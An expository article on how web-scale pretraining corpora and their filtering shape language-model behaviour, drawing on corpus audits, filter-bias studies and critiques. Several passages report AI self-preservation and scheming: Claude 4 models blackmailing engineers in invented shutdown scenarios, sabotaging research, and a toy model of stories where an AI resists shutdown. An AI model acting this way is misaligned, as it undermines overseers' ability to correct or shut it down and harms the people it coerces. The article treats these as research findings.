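# Web-scale pretraining corpora as an unauthored specification of model behaviour

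## How scraped text comes to set a model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, the body of text on which its developers first train it. The corpus includes forum threads, news articles, short stories and computer code, and most of it comes from the public web. The people who wrote this text were addressing other people, and hardly any meant to instruct a machine. Developers later train the model to act as an assistant, and some publish documents that describe how it should behave.

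A specification is whatever determines how a system should or will behave. The word usually refers to a published document, but a corpus can also determine a model's behaviour, even though nobody wrote it for that purpose. Researchers have begun to ask how many of a model's dispositions (stable tendencies in what it says or does, such as a political lean or a readiness to deceive) come from the corpus, and how many of those persist after later training. The answer depends partly on the mathematics of prediction and partly on what developers do to the text before training.

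### What prediction rewards

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program looks up the token that did follow and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. A token with probability 1 costs nothing. At probability 0.5 the cost is 0.69, in natural logarithms, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Hewitt and Deas, in *Pretraining*, their lecture notes for a Columbia University course, write the objective as the average of this penalty over the corpus, which training tries to make as small as possible:

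L(θ) = average of −log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and θ stands for the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers. The only way to lower L is to predict the corpus better, and the formula has no term for truth or good conduct.

A small invented case shows what follows for behaviour. Suppose a corpus holds 100 stories in which engineers move to switch off an AI, all worded alike up to the moment of decision. In 70 of them the AI resists, and in 30 it complies. Let p be the probability that the model gives to resisting. Its average penalty at that point in the story is

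L(p) = −[0.70 ln p + 0.30 ln(1 − p)]

A model that assigns equal probability to resistance and compliance has a penalty of 0.693. A model that assigns resistance a probability of p = 0.9 has a higher penalty, 0.765, because it gives compliance a probability of only 0.1, yet 30 of the stories show it. Setting the slope of L to zero gives 0.70/p = 0.30/(1 − p), so the minimum lies at p = 0.70, where the penalty is 0.611. The fitted model therefore writes resistance into 70 of every 100 stories it generates from this opening.

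If a developer deletes half of the 70 resisting stories, the corpus holds 35 of them and 30 complying ones, and the same calculation puts the minimum at a resistance probability of 35/65, or about 0.54. The deletion changes what the model does, although nobody wrote a rule about shutdown. The developer could instead keep all 70 resisting stories and include each complying story seven times, which lowers the probability of resistance to 70/280, or 0.25.

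In any context, the average penalty equals the entropy of the corpus's own frequencies (a measure of how unpredictable the continuation is) plus a term for the mismatch between those frequencies and the model's probabilities. The mismatch is zero only when the two agree, so the average penalty can't fall below the entropy, which is the 0.611 above. Hewitt and Deas give a standard formula for the loss of a trained model, which has a similar floor that no amount of data or computing power can remove, because real language is uncertain.

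Real models differ from the toy case in two ways. First, long passages rarely recur word for word, so a network has to pool what it learns from similar contexts. A film summary or a forum argument about robots may therefore shift the odds in a shutdown story, though how much is an empirical question. Second, the frequencies depend on context. A base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant, can continue a thriller's opening quite differently from a safety manual's. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how earlier researchers got a rough assistant out of a base model by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The samples made helpful replies the most likely continuation without changing the model's parameters.

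The match with corpus frequencies applies only to the base model. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares base models with the finished versions developers build from them, and reports that the base model fits recorded human responses better in almost every pairing. If an assistant gives an answer with probability 0.70, the answer's frequency in the corpus may differ.

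### From the crawl to the assistant

Few developers publish enough for others to follow these steps in a real model. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the official documents of 41 model releases against a fixed list of disclosure criteria. Thirty-seven releases adequately stated how much data went into pretraining, but only three met the criterion for saying which subject areas or sources the data came from, and only two met the criterion for languages. One of the three was Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released its training data and code along with the model, as described in *Olmo 3*. The whole pipeline is therefore open to inspection, though the largest version has 32 billion parameters, which is modest by commercial standards.

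The raw material is Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages copied by an automated program. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 of its snapshots, up to the end of 2024. Software first extracts the readable text from each page and discards the markup. The extraction method affects how well the trained model performs. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models on the output of three extraction methods in *DataComp-LM*, a testbed for comparing ways of building a corpus. The models' average scores on a set of language tasks ranged from 20.7 to 24.5.

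The Olmo pipeline next applies rules of thumb to drop pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or well-known spam phrases. It then uses a small classifier to predict each page's language and keeps only those classified as English. Finally, it removes duplicates in three passes, first exact copies, then near copies that differ in little more than a header or footer, and then long passages that recur across pages.

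| Stage of the Olmo 3 web data | Documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 252.6 billion |
| After rules of thumb and language identification | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Drawn on for the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Removing duplicates changes the frequencies a model learns. If a thousand sites have copied a story, removing the duplicates reduces its count from a thousand to one.

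A quality classifier then scores what is left. In the usual method, as Hewitt and Deas explain it, developers choose documents they regard as good and train a classifier to output the probability that a page belongs with them rather than with a random sample of web text. They then rank the whole pool by that score and keep the top. The results depend on which examples they choose. Li and colleagues tried several sets and did best with a mixture of machine-generated instructions and answers and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. With the top 10 per cent of pages kept, this mixture gave a score of 41.0 on their main set of tasks, against 35.7 when Wikipedia supplied the examples. They also found that human judgements of quality were of little help in picking out good training data. "Quality" here means resemblance to text that has raised test scores before. Ettinger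 and colleagues used the same two sources and added two collections of chatbot conversations, so their classifier rates a page highly when it reads somewhat like an assistant's answer.

They sorted pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality bands, then discarded the lowest bands and repeated the highest up to seven times, rather than applying a single cut-off. Giving some documents a larger share of training than they would naturally have is called upsampling. It is the copying step from the toy example on a much larger scale.

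The last choice before training is the domain mixture, the share of text from each source or topic. Of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix, web pages supply 76.1 per cent, scientific PDFs 13.6 and computer code 6.9. Mathematical web pages and research papers account for most of the rest. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.04 per cent. The team chose the shares by training many small models and using them to predict which mix would do best on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. The winning mix leaned heavily towards science and software. Those tests measure skill, so the team did not measure at that stage how a mix affected the model's opinions or manners.

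By the end of the pipeline, about one crawled page in eighty had contributed anything to the training text. At roughly three words to every four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would still need more than 30,000 years to finish it. Newer corpora are larger. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar pipeline for English and Chinese, with Common Crawl pages up to October 2025, and reports 20.7 trillion training tokens in all. Hewitt and Deas list 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. JoyAI's filters also score pages for safety, so some developers do select text partly with conduct in mind.

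Pretraining on the mix then takes up most of the computation. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining and two short stages after it took about 47 of the 56 days of training. One of these stages, midtraining, continues next-token prediction on 100 billion tokens of selected documents. More than half of that text is synthetic (written or rewritten by models) and consists of worked mathematics, questions and answers, sample reasoning, and instructions with replies. The other short stage extends the length of text the model can handle at once.

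The remaining nine days went to post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. The model first imitates example conversations. It then trains on pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one in each pair. Finally, it produces its own answers and receives rewards for good ones, which is called reinforcement learning. The developer's idea of how an assistant should behave becomes the main target only in post-training, after the network has been fitted to nearly six trillion tokens of other people's writing.

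### Written rules and implied ones

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a deliberately written specification of how the company intends its models to behave, divided into sections that anyone can look up. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some rules are hard limits that no user can lift, while others are defaults that users or developers may change. Short examples settle doubtful cases. For instance, a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get it without first having to justify the venture ethically. Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text, and the company revises the document in response to public criticism.

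Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its model Claude. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) reports that an earlier version focused more on explicit principles and guardrails than on judgement in particular situations. Anthropic told Axios that it builds the document's values directly into training.

Because such rules are written as sentences, people can test them one at a time. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) picked out 225 clauses or points of the Model Spec, wrote 596 prompts to test them, and used another model to grade the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts are few for so broad a document and are not weighted by importance. But when a model fails, a reader can still identify the clause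 it broke.

No sentence in the shutdown stories gives the figure 0.70, so to find it someone has to count the stories or sample the model many times. No one can change the figure directly, either. A curator, who chooses a corpus's sources, filters and mixture, can add, drop or repeat text, but dropping a story about a defiant machine also removes its plot, dialogue and facts about computers.

Unlike a written specification, the implied one has no gaps, because a language model assigns probabilities to every possible next token in any context, including contexts that no rule-writer imagined. In explaining why models still depart from its Model Spec, OpenAI says that real use produces endless rare situations and that "no training process can cover everything." It adds that models can learn the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations. In either case the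 model still produces some behaviour, and the corpus is an obvious candidate for its source.

Developers can also give a model an authored specification as more text to predict. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had a model write fictional stories about AIs that follow Anthropic's constitution, then trained on those stories as if they were ordinary documents.

### Three versions of the thesis

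The claim that a corpus specifies behaviour comes in three strengths, and evidence for a weaker one often passes for evidence for a stronger.

According to the origin version, dispositions begin in the corpus. In the toy case, a model trained on the thinned corpus should therefore resist shutdown less often than one trained on the full corpus, even before any post-training. Marks and colleagues defend a similar view. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In one of their examples, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock motif in writing about AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that particular goal. The prompt had already supplied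 the secrecy, however, so the example shows where the content of the goal came from but gives very little evidence about whether the model has a secret goal.

Some habits seem to come from later training. OpenAI reports that its models now learn through reinforcement learning to show their working before they answer a hard calculation, which previously required an explicit rule. The corpus may still have supplied the pattern that the rewards strengthened.

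In the default version, the corpus determines the model's behaviour wherever later training gives no guidance. If post-training consists of conversations about cooking and tax returns, the assistant would still be expected to resist being switched off about as often as it learned to from stories in the corpus. Researchers call this fallback behaviour the pretraining prior. One reader of *the void*, an essay on the assistant character, took its core insight to be that developers built the character from "a highly underspecified starting point" and that what people say about language models partly filled in the gaps.

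Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in invented scenarios where the model faced being shut down. They considered whether post-training had encouraged the blackmail, but concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training was chat, whereas in the scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools. They concluded that it then reverted to expectations about AIs that it had most likely picked up from science fiction. In a related test where the model could sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, since an unfamiliar name takes the model further from the character that safety training had shaped, but it does not show which texts the expectations came from.

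The boldest version is the resistance version, in which the corpus continues to shape behaviour even where later training pushes the other way. If the two toy models, at 0.70 and 0.54, were given the same post-training, with plenty of examples of an assistant accepting shutdown, both rates should fall. Under the resistance version, the first model's rate would still be higher than the second's. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern. After identical post-training, a model whose pretraining included extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for a model pretrained on the ordinary corpus.

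The remaining gap of 25 points shows that this post-training did not erase the difference. Twice as much post-training, or the same amount aimed more directly at the behaviour, might have done so. One result in the same study does not fit a simple account in which models inherit the behaviour described in their training text. A model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI ended up, after post-training, better behaved than the one trained on the ordinary corpus.

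## Audits of the corpora: what is crawled and which writers the filters remove

If a corpus specifies behaviour, auditors need to find out what it contains. They inspect the text, or the rules that select it, usually without training a model. They count the sites a corpus draws on, compare the pages a filter keeps with the pages it drops, and try to establish who wrote the pages in each group. Selection starts before any filter runs, because no crawler can fetch every page on the web.

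### How Common Crawl chooses its pages

For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, a Mozilla Foundation study, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer and read the organisation's public mailing list. Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after leaving Google, because he worried that Google's store of data would make the company a "monopoly of innovation". For most of Common Crawl's history, its users were researchers from many fields, and around 2020 it had a single employee. Developers of language models have since become its main users. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) still describes Common Crawl as central to most AI training.

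Common Crawl used to rely mostly on lists of addresses that other companies donated. Since 2017 it has ranked sites by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from all the others. In the standard formula, the score of a site x is

H(x) = sum over all other sites y of 1/d(y, x)

where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. If three sites link to a local newspaper directly and four more reach it in two steps, the newspaper scores 3 + 4 × ½ = 5. Google's PageRank gives a link more weight when it comes from an important site, whereas harmonic centrality weighs all linking sites alike. Common Crawl's engineer told Baack that it is better at avoiding spam.

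A higher score makes a site more likely to enter a crawl, and the crawler fetches more of its pages. The scores are stored in a database that held 25 billion known addresses in August 2023. The program raises the priority of addresses that are new or that it hasn't visited for a while, then works down the ranking until it fills a monthly quota of about three billion pages. The director said a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk. About half the addresses in each monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one.

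Wikipedia therefore turns up every time, and a site with few links to it may never appear. Baack argues that this leaves out communities with little presence online, but he infers this from how the ranking works and did not count the missing sites. The crawler also runs from the United States, so multilingual sites tend to send it their English version. Facebook has long blocked it, and the *New York Times* and a growing number of other publishers now do the same. Common Crawl's staff avoid removing anything except spam, even hate speech, because a researcher might want to study it. The engineer rejected as "absolutely not true" the common belief that the archive holds the entire web.

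In their DataComp-LM experiments, Li and colleagues also tested whether links are a good guide to useful text. They ranked pages by PageRank and kept the top fifth. The resulting model scored 26.1 on their main set of tasks, against 27.5 without that selection. But all the pages in the test had already passed Common Crawl's own ranking, so the experiment didn't measure what pages that Common Crawl never fetched would have added.

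### Inventories, word lists and toxicity filters

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) was the first detailed audit of a filtered corpus. It examined C4, which Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and used to train their T5 models. Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 in stages to see what each stage removed. The snapshot held 1.1 billion English pages. Rules about punctuation, length and repetition, along with a stricter language test, reduced these to 395 million. The Google researchers then deleted every page containing any word on a public list of obscene words, which left 365 million.

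That last step removed under 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the tokens. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept, as one would expect when a single word anywhere on a page is enough to remove it.

Google's patent site was the largest source of the text that remained after filtering, followed by Wikipedia and then by newspapers and scientific journals. Some of the patents were machine translations. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3 per cent came from servers in the United States. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 per cent, though each has tens of millions of English speakers. Server location only roughly indicates where a page was written, because many site owners rent server space abroad.

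Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's In My Big Data?*, extended this kind of inventory to ten corpora, using software that counts and searches 35 terabytes of text. The corpora differed a good deal. C4 draws on a wide spread of sites, whereas a single repository of scientific preprints supplied more than 12 per cent of RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the corpus behind Meta's first Llama model. About half of RedPajama's documents were duplicates. An automatic classifier found toxic language in 1 to 16.5 per cent of documents, depending on the corpus. Two models trained on web text may therefore have seen the same kinds of content at quite different frequencies.

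C4's last filtering step removed pages using a word list originally made to stop a search engine from suggesting obscenities as people typed. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in deleted pages. In a sample of 50 deleted pages, they judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

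They also estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The word list had removed 42 per cent of the pages labelled African American English and 32 per cent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those labelled white-aligned.

A later study, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), suggests that many of the pages behind the 42 per cent deletion rate weren't in African American English. Three native speakers of the dialect, all with some training in linguistics, read pages from C4 that the same dialect model had labelled as African American English. They found features of the dialect in 44.7 per cent of the pages to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those to which it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the mislabelled pages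 were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

Independent evidence supports the direction of the finding. Deas and colleagues ran a second program that recognises 17 grammatical constructions, such as the missing verb in "he at home", and all of them became rarer after filtering with the word list. Their readers' judgements also suggest that simply adding more text in the dialect to a corpus may not be enough. More than a quarter of the pages in the dialect struck the three readers as possibly unsuitable for a model to imitate or as reinforcing stereotypes, and some of the pages came from companies adopting the dialect in their social media posts. That figure is uncertain because the readers hardly agreed on which pages were stereotyped.

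Developers now often use trained toxicity classifiers alongside or instead of word lists. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), for example, describes a corpus of openly licensed text filtered with two classifiers trained on a public collection of toxic comments. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports, tested the filters they found there, and concluded that such filters reduce harmful content but also make vulnerable groups less well represented.

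Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, followed this up by running four filters over sentences from about 100,000 Common Crawl documents. The filters included C4's word list and a classifier from the same toolkit that the Common Pile team used. C4's list flagged 76.8 per cent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. The sample held only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so these percentages support a comparison between groups but don't mean that three quarters of all writing about transgender people is removed. A separate list of slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5 per cent) than of those that mentioned cisgender people (5.7 per cent).

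The choice of tool greatly affected how many sentences mentioning Central Americans were flagged. C4's list flagged 99.3 per cent of them, the toolkit's classifier 8.1 per cent and another classifier 0.4 per cent. The list flags only sentences that contain particular words, so nearly all of these must have contained one, yet the classifiers seldom rated them toxic.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters had flagged. The researchers had oversampled sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the filters' error rate on ordinary web text may be lower. All four filters also passed 2,948 sentences that a separate moderation model marked as toxic or demeaning.

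### How a quality classifier works

Word lists and toxicity filters are meant to remove bad text, while a quality classifier is meant to find good text, using examples its builder supplies. For GPT-3, the 2020 model from which the first ChatGPT descended, OpenAI used Wikipedia, collections of books, and web pages linked in popular Reddit posts as positive examples. The negative examples were a random sample of Common Crawl, so nobody had judged any of them to be bad.

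The program turns each text into counts of words and short phrases. It then learns a weight for every word or phrase, positive if it is commoner in the good examples and negative if it is commoner in the random ones. For a new page it adds up the weighted counts and converts the total, s, into a probability:

P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is the number of times the first word or phrase occurs, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. In an invented example, b is 0 and the weights are 1.5 for "according to", 1 for "parliament" and −0.5 for "my". A news report that contains each of them once has s = 2 and a probability of 0.88, whether or not the report is accurate. A diary entry that uses "my" four times and neither of the others has s = −2 and a probability of 0.12.

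Finally, the developer sets a rule for which pages to keep based on their scores. OpenAI sampled pages at random, with better odds for higher scores, so some low-scoring pages were kept. Others use a fixed cut-off. The makers of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, chose theirs to get the amount of text they needed.

Newer filters keep the same basic design but start from different examples. The two in the lower rows of this table became standard baselines after 2024.

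| Filter | Model of good text | Which pages stay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia, books, pages linked from popular Reddit posts | A random draw that favours high scores |
| DataComp-LM | Machine-generated instructions with answers, and Reddit posts that explain things simply | The top 10 per cent |
| FineWeb-Edu | Pages that a Llama 3 model rated as educational | Those with a predicted rating of at least 3 out of 5 |

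### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of whose writing passes such a filter. The researchers used American high-school newspapers because they wanted text that varied by place and income but stayed within one genre. They collected 910,000 articles, published between 2010 and 2019, from the websites of 1,410 schools. They then used postcodes to match each school to census figures on house prices, education and rural population.

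OpenAI had not released its filter, so researchers built a replica from the published description. They trained it on 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages and an equal amount of randomly selected Common Crawl text. The replica correctly classified 91.7 per cent of the text held out from training.

The first analysis was a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, which estimates the effect of each feature on an article's score while holding the others fixed. An article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher than one about food. Doubling the length raised the score by about 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5.

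They then averaged the scores for each of 968 schools. Averages were higher at larger schools and in areas that were more urban or had more graduates or more expensive homes. Each effect was small by itself. A score one percentage point higher corresponded to 14 points more urban population, 17 points more adults with degrees, house prices twice as high, or roughly four times as many pupils.

Small effects can add up. One school might be in an entirely rural county where 20 per cent of adults have degrees, and another in an entirely urban county where 60 per cent do, with four times the house prices and four times the pupils. On the study's coefficients, their average scores would differ by about 12 points. Still, all these factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Contrary to the general pattern, public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones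 when the other factors were held fixed.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the filter scores students at richer schools higher because they write better, by comparing its scores with three other standards of quality. Among nearly 18,000 news articles, those from reliable and unreliable outlets had statistically indistinguishable scores. For 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The exam question mattered far more than the marks, with essays about advertising scoring 67 points above those on the baseline question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than both prize-winning non-fiction and a collection of amateur fiction.

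The comparison with news outlets is the strongest evidence against the filter, because few people would call a page high quality if its facts were wrong. The school result is weaker than its fame suggests. All the schools used one website template, the articles are amateur work in a narrow genre, and a postcode is only a rough guide to the teenagers who live there. The school-level regression also didn't control for the articles' topics. If urban school papers print more about national politics, the filter's strong response to that subject could account for part of the gap.

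### Websites whose owners describe themselves

A larger study two years later could partly separate subject from author. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with a page where the owner describes themselves. From those pages they extracted the site's main topic, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, the person's occupations or other roles, and the country. They then ran ten filters over one other page chosen at random from each site: five quality models, four language detectors, and a set of rules about length and repetition.

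Since developers choose different cut-offs, the researchers simulated two extremes for most of the filters, keeping only the top-scoring tenth of pages or removing only the lowest-scoring tenth. If a filter's scores were unrelated to the author's occupation, it would keep about 10 per cent of every group's pages in the first case and remove about 10 per cent in the second. The classifiers below differ only in their examples of good text.

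| Examples of good text | Kept at high rates (top tenth) | Removed at high rates (bottom tenth) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books, Reddit-linked pages | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, estate agents 24% |
| Reddit-linked pages only | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35% | Home inspectors 31%, estate agents 26% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
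| Wikipedia only | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

The pattern closely matches the examples. Reddit has many readers who make games and software, and Wikipedia has long articles on opera singers. Pages that used more of an occupation's own vocabulary scored higher if the occupation already scored well, but the same or lower if it was at the bottom.

When Lucy and colleagues put topic, region, length and type of owner into one regression, topic generally had the strongest effect on the quality scores. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations did score lower, but the relationship was small. These results suggest that much of the selection depends on subject matter, and less of it on class itself. They don't refute the school-newspaper study, because subject and social position are correlated, and a filter that removes pages about house repairs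 also removes the people who write them.

Individuals did better than organisations under nearly every filter, even within a topic, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations have money for editors. Also contrary to expectation, scores did not rise with a country's gross domestic product.

Geography affected filtering mainly through the language detectors, which are only supposed to check that a page is in English. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Asian sites still had the lowest English scores after the researchers controlled for topic. Some of these pages mixed English with another language. In others, the names of people, products and places lowered the score.

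These findings cover only people who own a website with an "about" page, which leaves out most people who post on forums or social media. The study did not consider race or gender, because few owners state them. It also tested each filter alone, whereas a real pipeline applies several in turn.

### From human examples to a model's ratings

FineWeb-Edu replaced a collection of human writing with a language model as the standard for judging quality. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) began with FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus they had built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a finished assistant model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. To keep the model from favouring highly technical pages, they instructed it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge.

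Running so large a model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller one to predict its ratings, using 410,000 of the rated pages, and tested it on the other 50,000. It separated pages rated 3 or more from the rest with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 82 per cent. The test treated Llama's ratings as the correct answers, so the score measures agreement with Llama and doesn't show whether a teacher would agree.

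The cut-off at 3 reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a rival corpus, reports that a cut-off at 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it gave the best balance between performance on tests of knowledge and on other tests. Compared with FineWeb, the filtered corpus contains much more about education, history and politics, and less about business, entertainment, travel and property.

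Deas and colleagues found a sharper change in dialect. The share of pages labelled as African American English fell roughly thirtyfold, from about 0.03 per cent in FineWeb to 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu. The dialect model is error-prone, but it labelled both corpora, so the comparison is more trustworthy than either figure. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English, especially in social media posts and song lyrics.

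*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) built a German corpus by having a newer Llama model rate 500,000 pages with FineWeb-Edu's prompt for educational quality. Penedo and colleagues wrote that prompt, a few paragraphs of instructions, to suit American school levels and English-language tests. It now helps determine which German pages a model learns from.

### The curators' reply

Curators can defend filtering on the grounds that it works. Penedo and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in their data. On a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, accuracy rose from 33 per cent with FineWeb to 37 per cent with FineWeb-Edu, and on a set of science questions it rose from 46 to 57 per cent. Li and colleagues found that using their own examples of good text instead of a close imitation of GPT-3's raised scores by 3.5 points on the main set of tasks. When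 they deleted passages matching exam questions from the corpus, the model's score on the multiple-choice exam went from 51.8 to 52.7, so leaked questions did not explain their results.

The raw crawl isn't neutral either. It consists of whatever pages the link ranking selected, including a lot of spam, menus and repeated boilerplate. Gururangan and colleagues accept this and argue that every selection reflects a view of which language is worth including, so no corpus can be truly general-purpose. They ask curators to report what they chose and why, and to test whom those choices disadvantage.

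The defence holds only for what the tests measured. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only academic benchmarks, on models without any post-training. Li and colleagues did not measure fairness, safety or performance in other languages. A filter tuned on school-style questions will select school-style text, and the higher score then seems to confirm the choice. Even by these measures, filtering doesn't guarantee gains. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes filters for several languages, and one of its Arabic classifiers produced a slightly worse model than no filtering did.

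### From contents to behaviour

An audit can establish that a corpus lacks certain pages but not what a model does as a result, and few of these studies tried to find out. Dodge and colleagues came closest. They asked a question-answering model built on T5, which was trained on C4, 294,000 questions about pairs of people from 15 ethnic groups. One example asked which of two women, an Arab and a Jew, was a bad driver, with nothing in the question to settle it. The model tended to attach good descriptions to Jewish people and bad ones to Arabs.

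In C4 paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2 per cent of emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent in paragraphs that mentioned "Arab". The gap was smaller in the corpus's *New York Times* articles, at 4.5 points, and absent in its Al Jazeera articles.

This is what one would expect if dispositions begin in the corpus, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. They picked the two groups because the model's answers about them were among the most extreme, and a match on two groups could be chance. The model's further training on question answering might also have added or altered the bias.

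There is even less evidence about how the deleted pages would have affected the model. In the invented shutdown stories, a count of 70 to 30 was enough to predict the model's behaviour because the stories were identical up to the decision. Web pages about same-sex marriage aren't matched in this way, so counting them isn't enough to predict the effect of removing them. Removing them might make a model more hostile to gay people, if the remaining pages are more hostile on average. It might equally make the model vaguer about the subject, or have no noticeable effect.

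Penedo and colleagues tested one consequence of filtering by comparing how well models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu could predict text from various sources. The FineWeb model was better at predicting tweets in African American English, Reddit threads and 4chan posts, while the FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. The filter had therefore changed which writers the base model could imitate well. Neither model had been through post-training, and the test measured only prediction, so assistants built from the two models might still express the same opinions.

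## Opinion surveys and the charge that large corpora favour dominant groups

Before most of the audits existed, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that each step in making a corpus, including crawling and filtering, favours the "hegemonic" viewpoint, the outlook of groups that already hold most social power. They therefore rejected the assumption that a corpus as large as Common Crawl must represent how people in general see the world.

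### Why a bigger corpus may not be a broader one

The argument begins with who writes online. Internet access is uneven, so web text over-represents younger people and people in richer countries. Popular sites narrow the range further. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that only 8.8 to 15 per cent were women or girls.

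The next premise is that platforms drive some people away. Bender and colleagues cite an ethnographer who documented cases of Twitter suspending people who had received death threats while leaving the senders' accounts open. The people who remain keep shaping the site to suit themselves, which makes it even less welcoming to others.

People who leave may set up their own sites, but crawlers are less likely to find those sites. One example is a community of older bloggers who write about age discrimination and attract few links. Filters then remove some of what crawlers find, as later audits of word lists and quality classifiers confirmed.

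The last premise is that social movements change how people talk about an issue, while a corpus stays as it was when collection ended. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people, covered them faster, and went back to articles about earlier cases. A model trained before then would have learned the older account. Bender and colleagues use the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on language models will preserve older, less inclusive views.

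The evidence for these premises varies. The Reddit and Wikipedia figures come from surveys that count users rather than the words each user wrote. The Twitter cases show that a platform can silence victims of harassment, but they don't show how much text the web lost as a result. The point about bloggers is inferred from their links, and it fits what Common Crawl's staff later told Baack about ranking sites. Bender and colleagues also predicted that even large companies couldn't afford to retrain models often enough to keep up. That prediction has held up less well, since developers now release new models every few months, though a new model may still be trained on old text.

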